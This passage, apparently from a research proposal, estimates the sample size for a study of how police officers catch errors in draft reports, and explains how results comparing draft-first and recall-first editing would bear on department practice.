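The study would need about 57 officers per group, or 228 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference if half of the errors survive draft-first editing and 35% survive a recall-first procedure. This estimate allows for some officers being better checkers than others. Hope and colleagues recruited more than 228 officers for their experiment on conferring, so a study of this size should be feasible.

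If only the group that could see its own account caught more errors, the benefit would come from having that account to compare with the draft, and departments would need to keep it on screen. If both recall-first groups signed more accurate reports but remembered the stop no better six weeks later, the procedure would protect the report but not the officer's later testimony. If recalling first led officers to sign more of the draft's errors, as the immediate test by Thomas and colleagues suggests it could, departments should save the officer's account and have someone else compare the draft with it.
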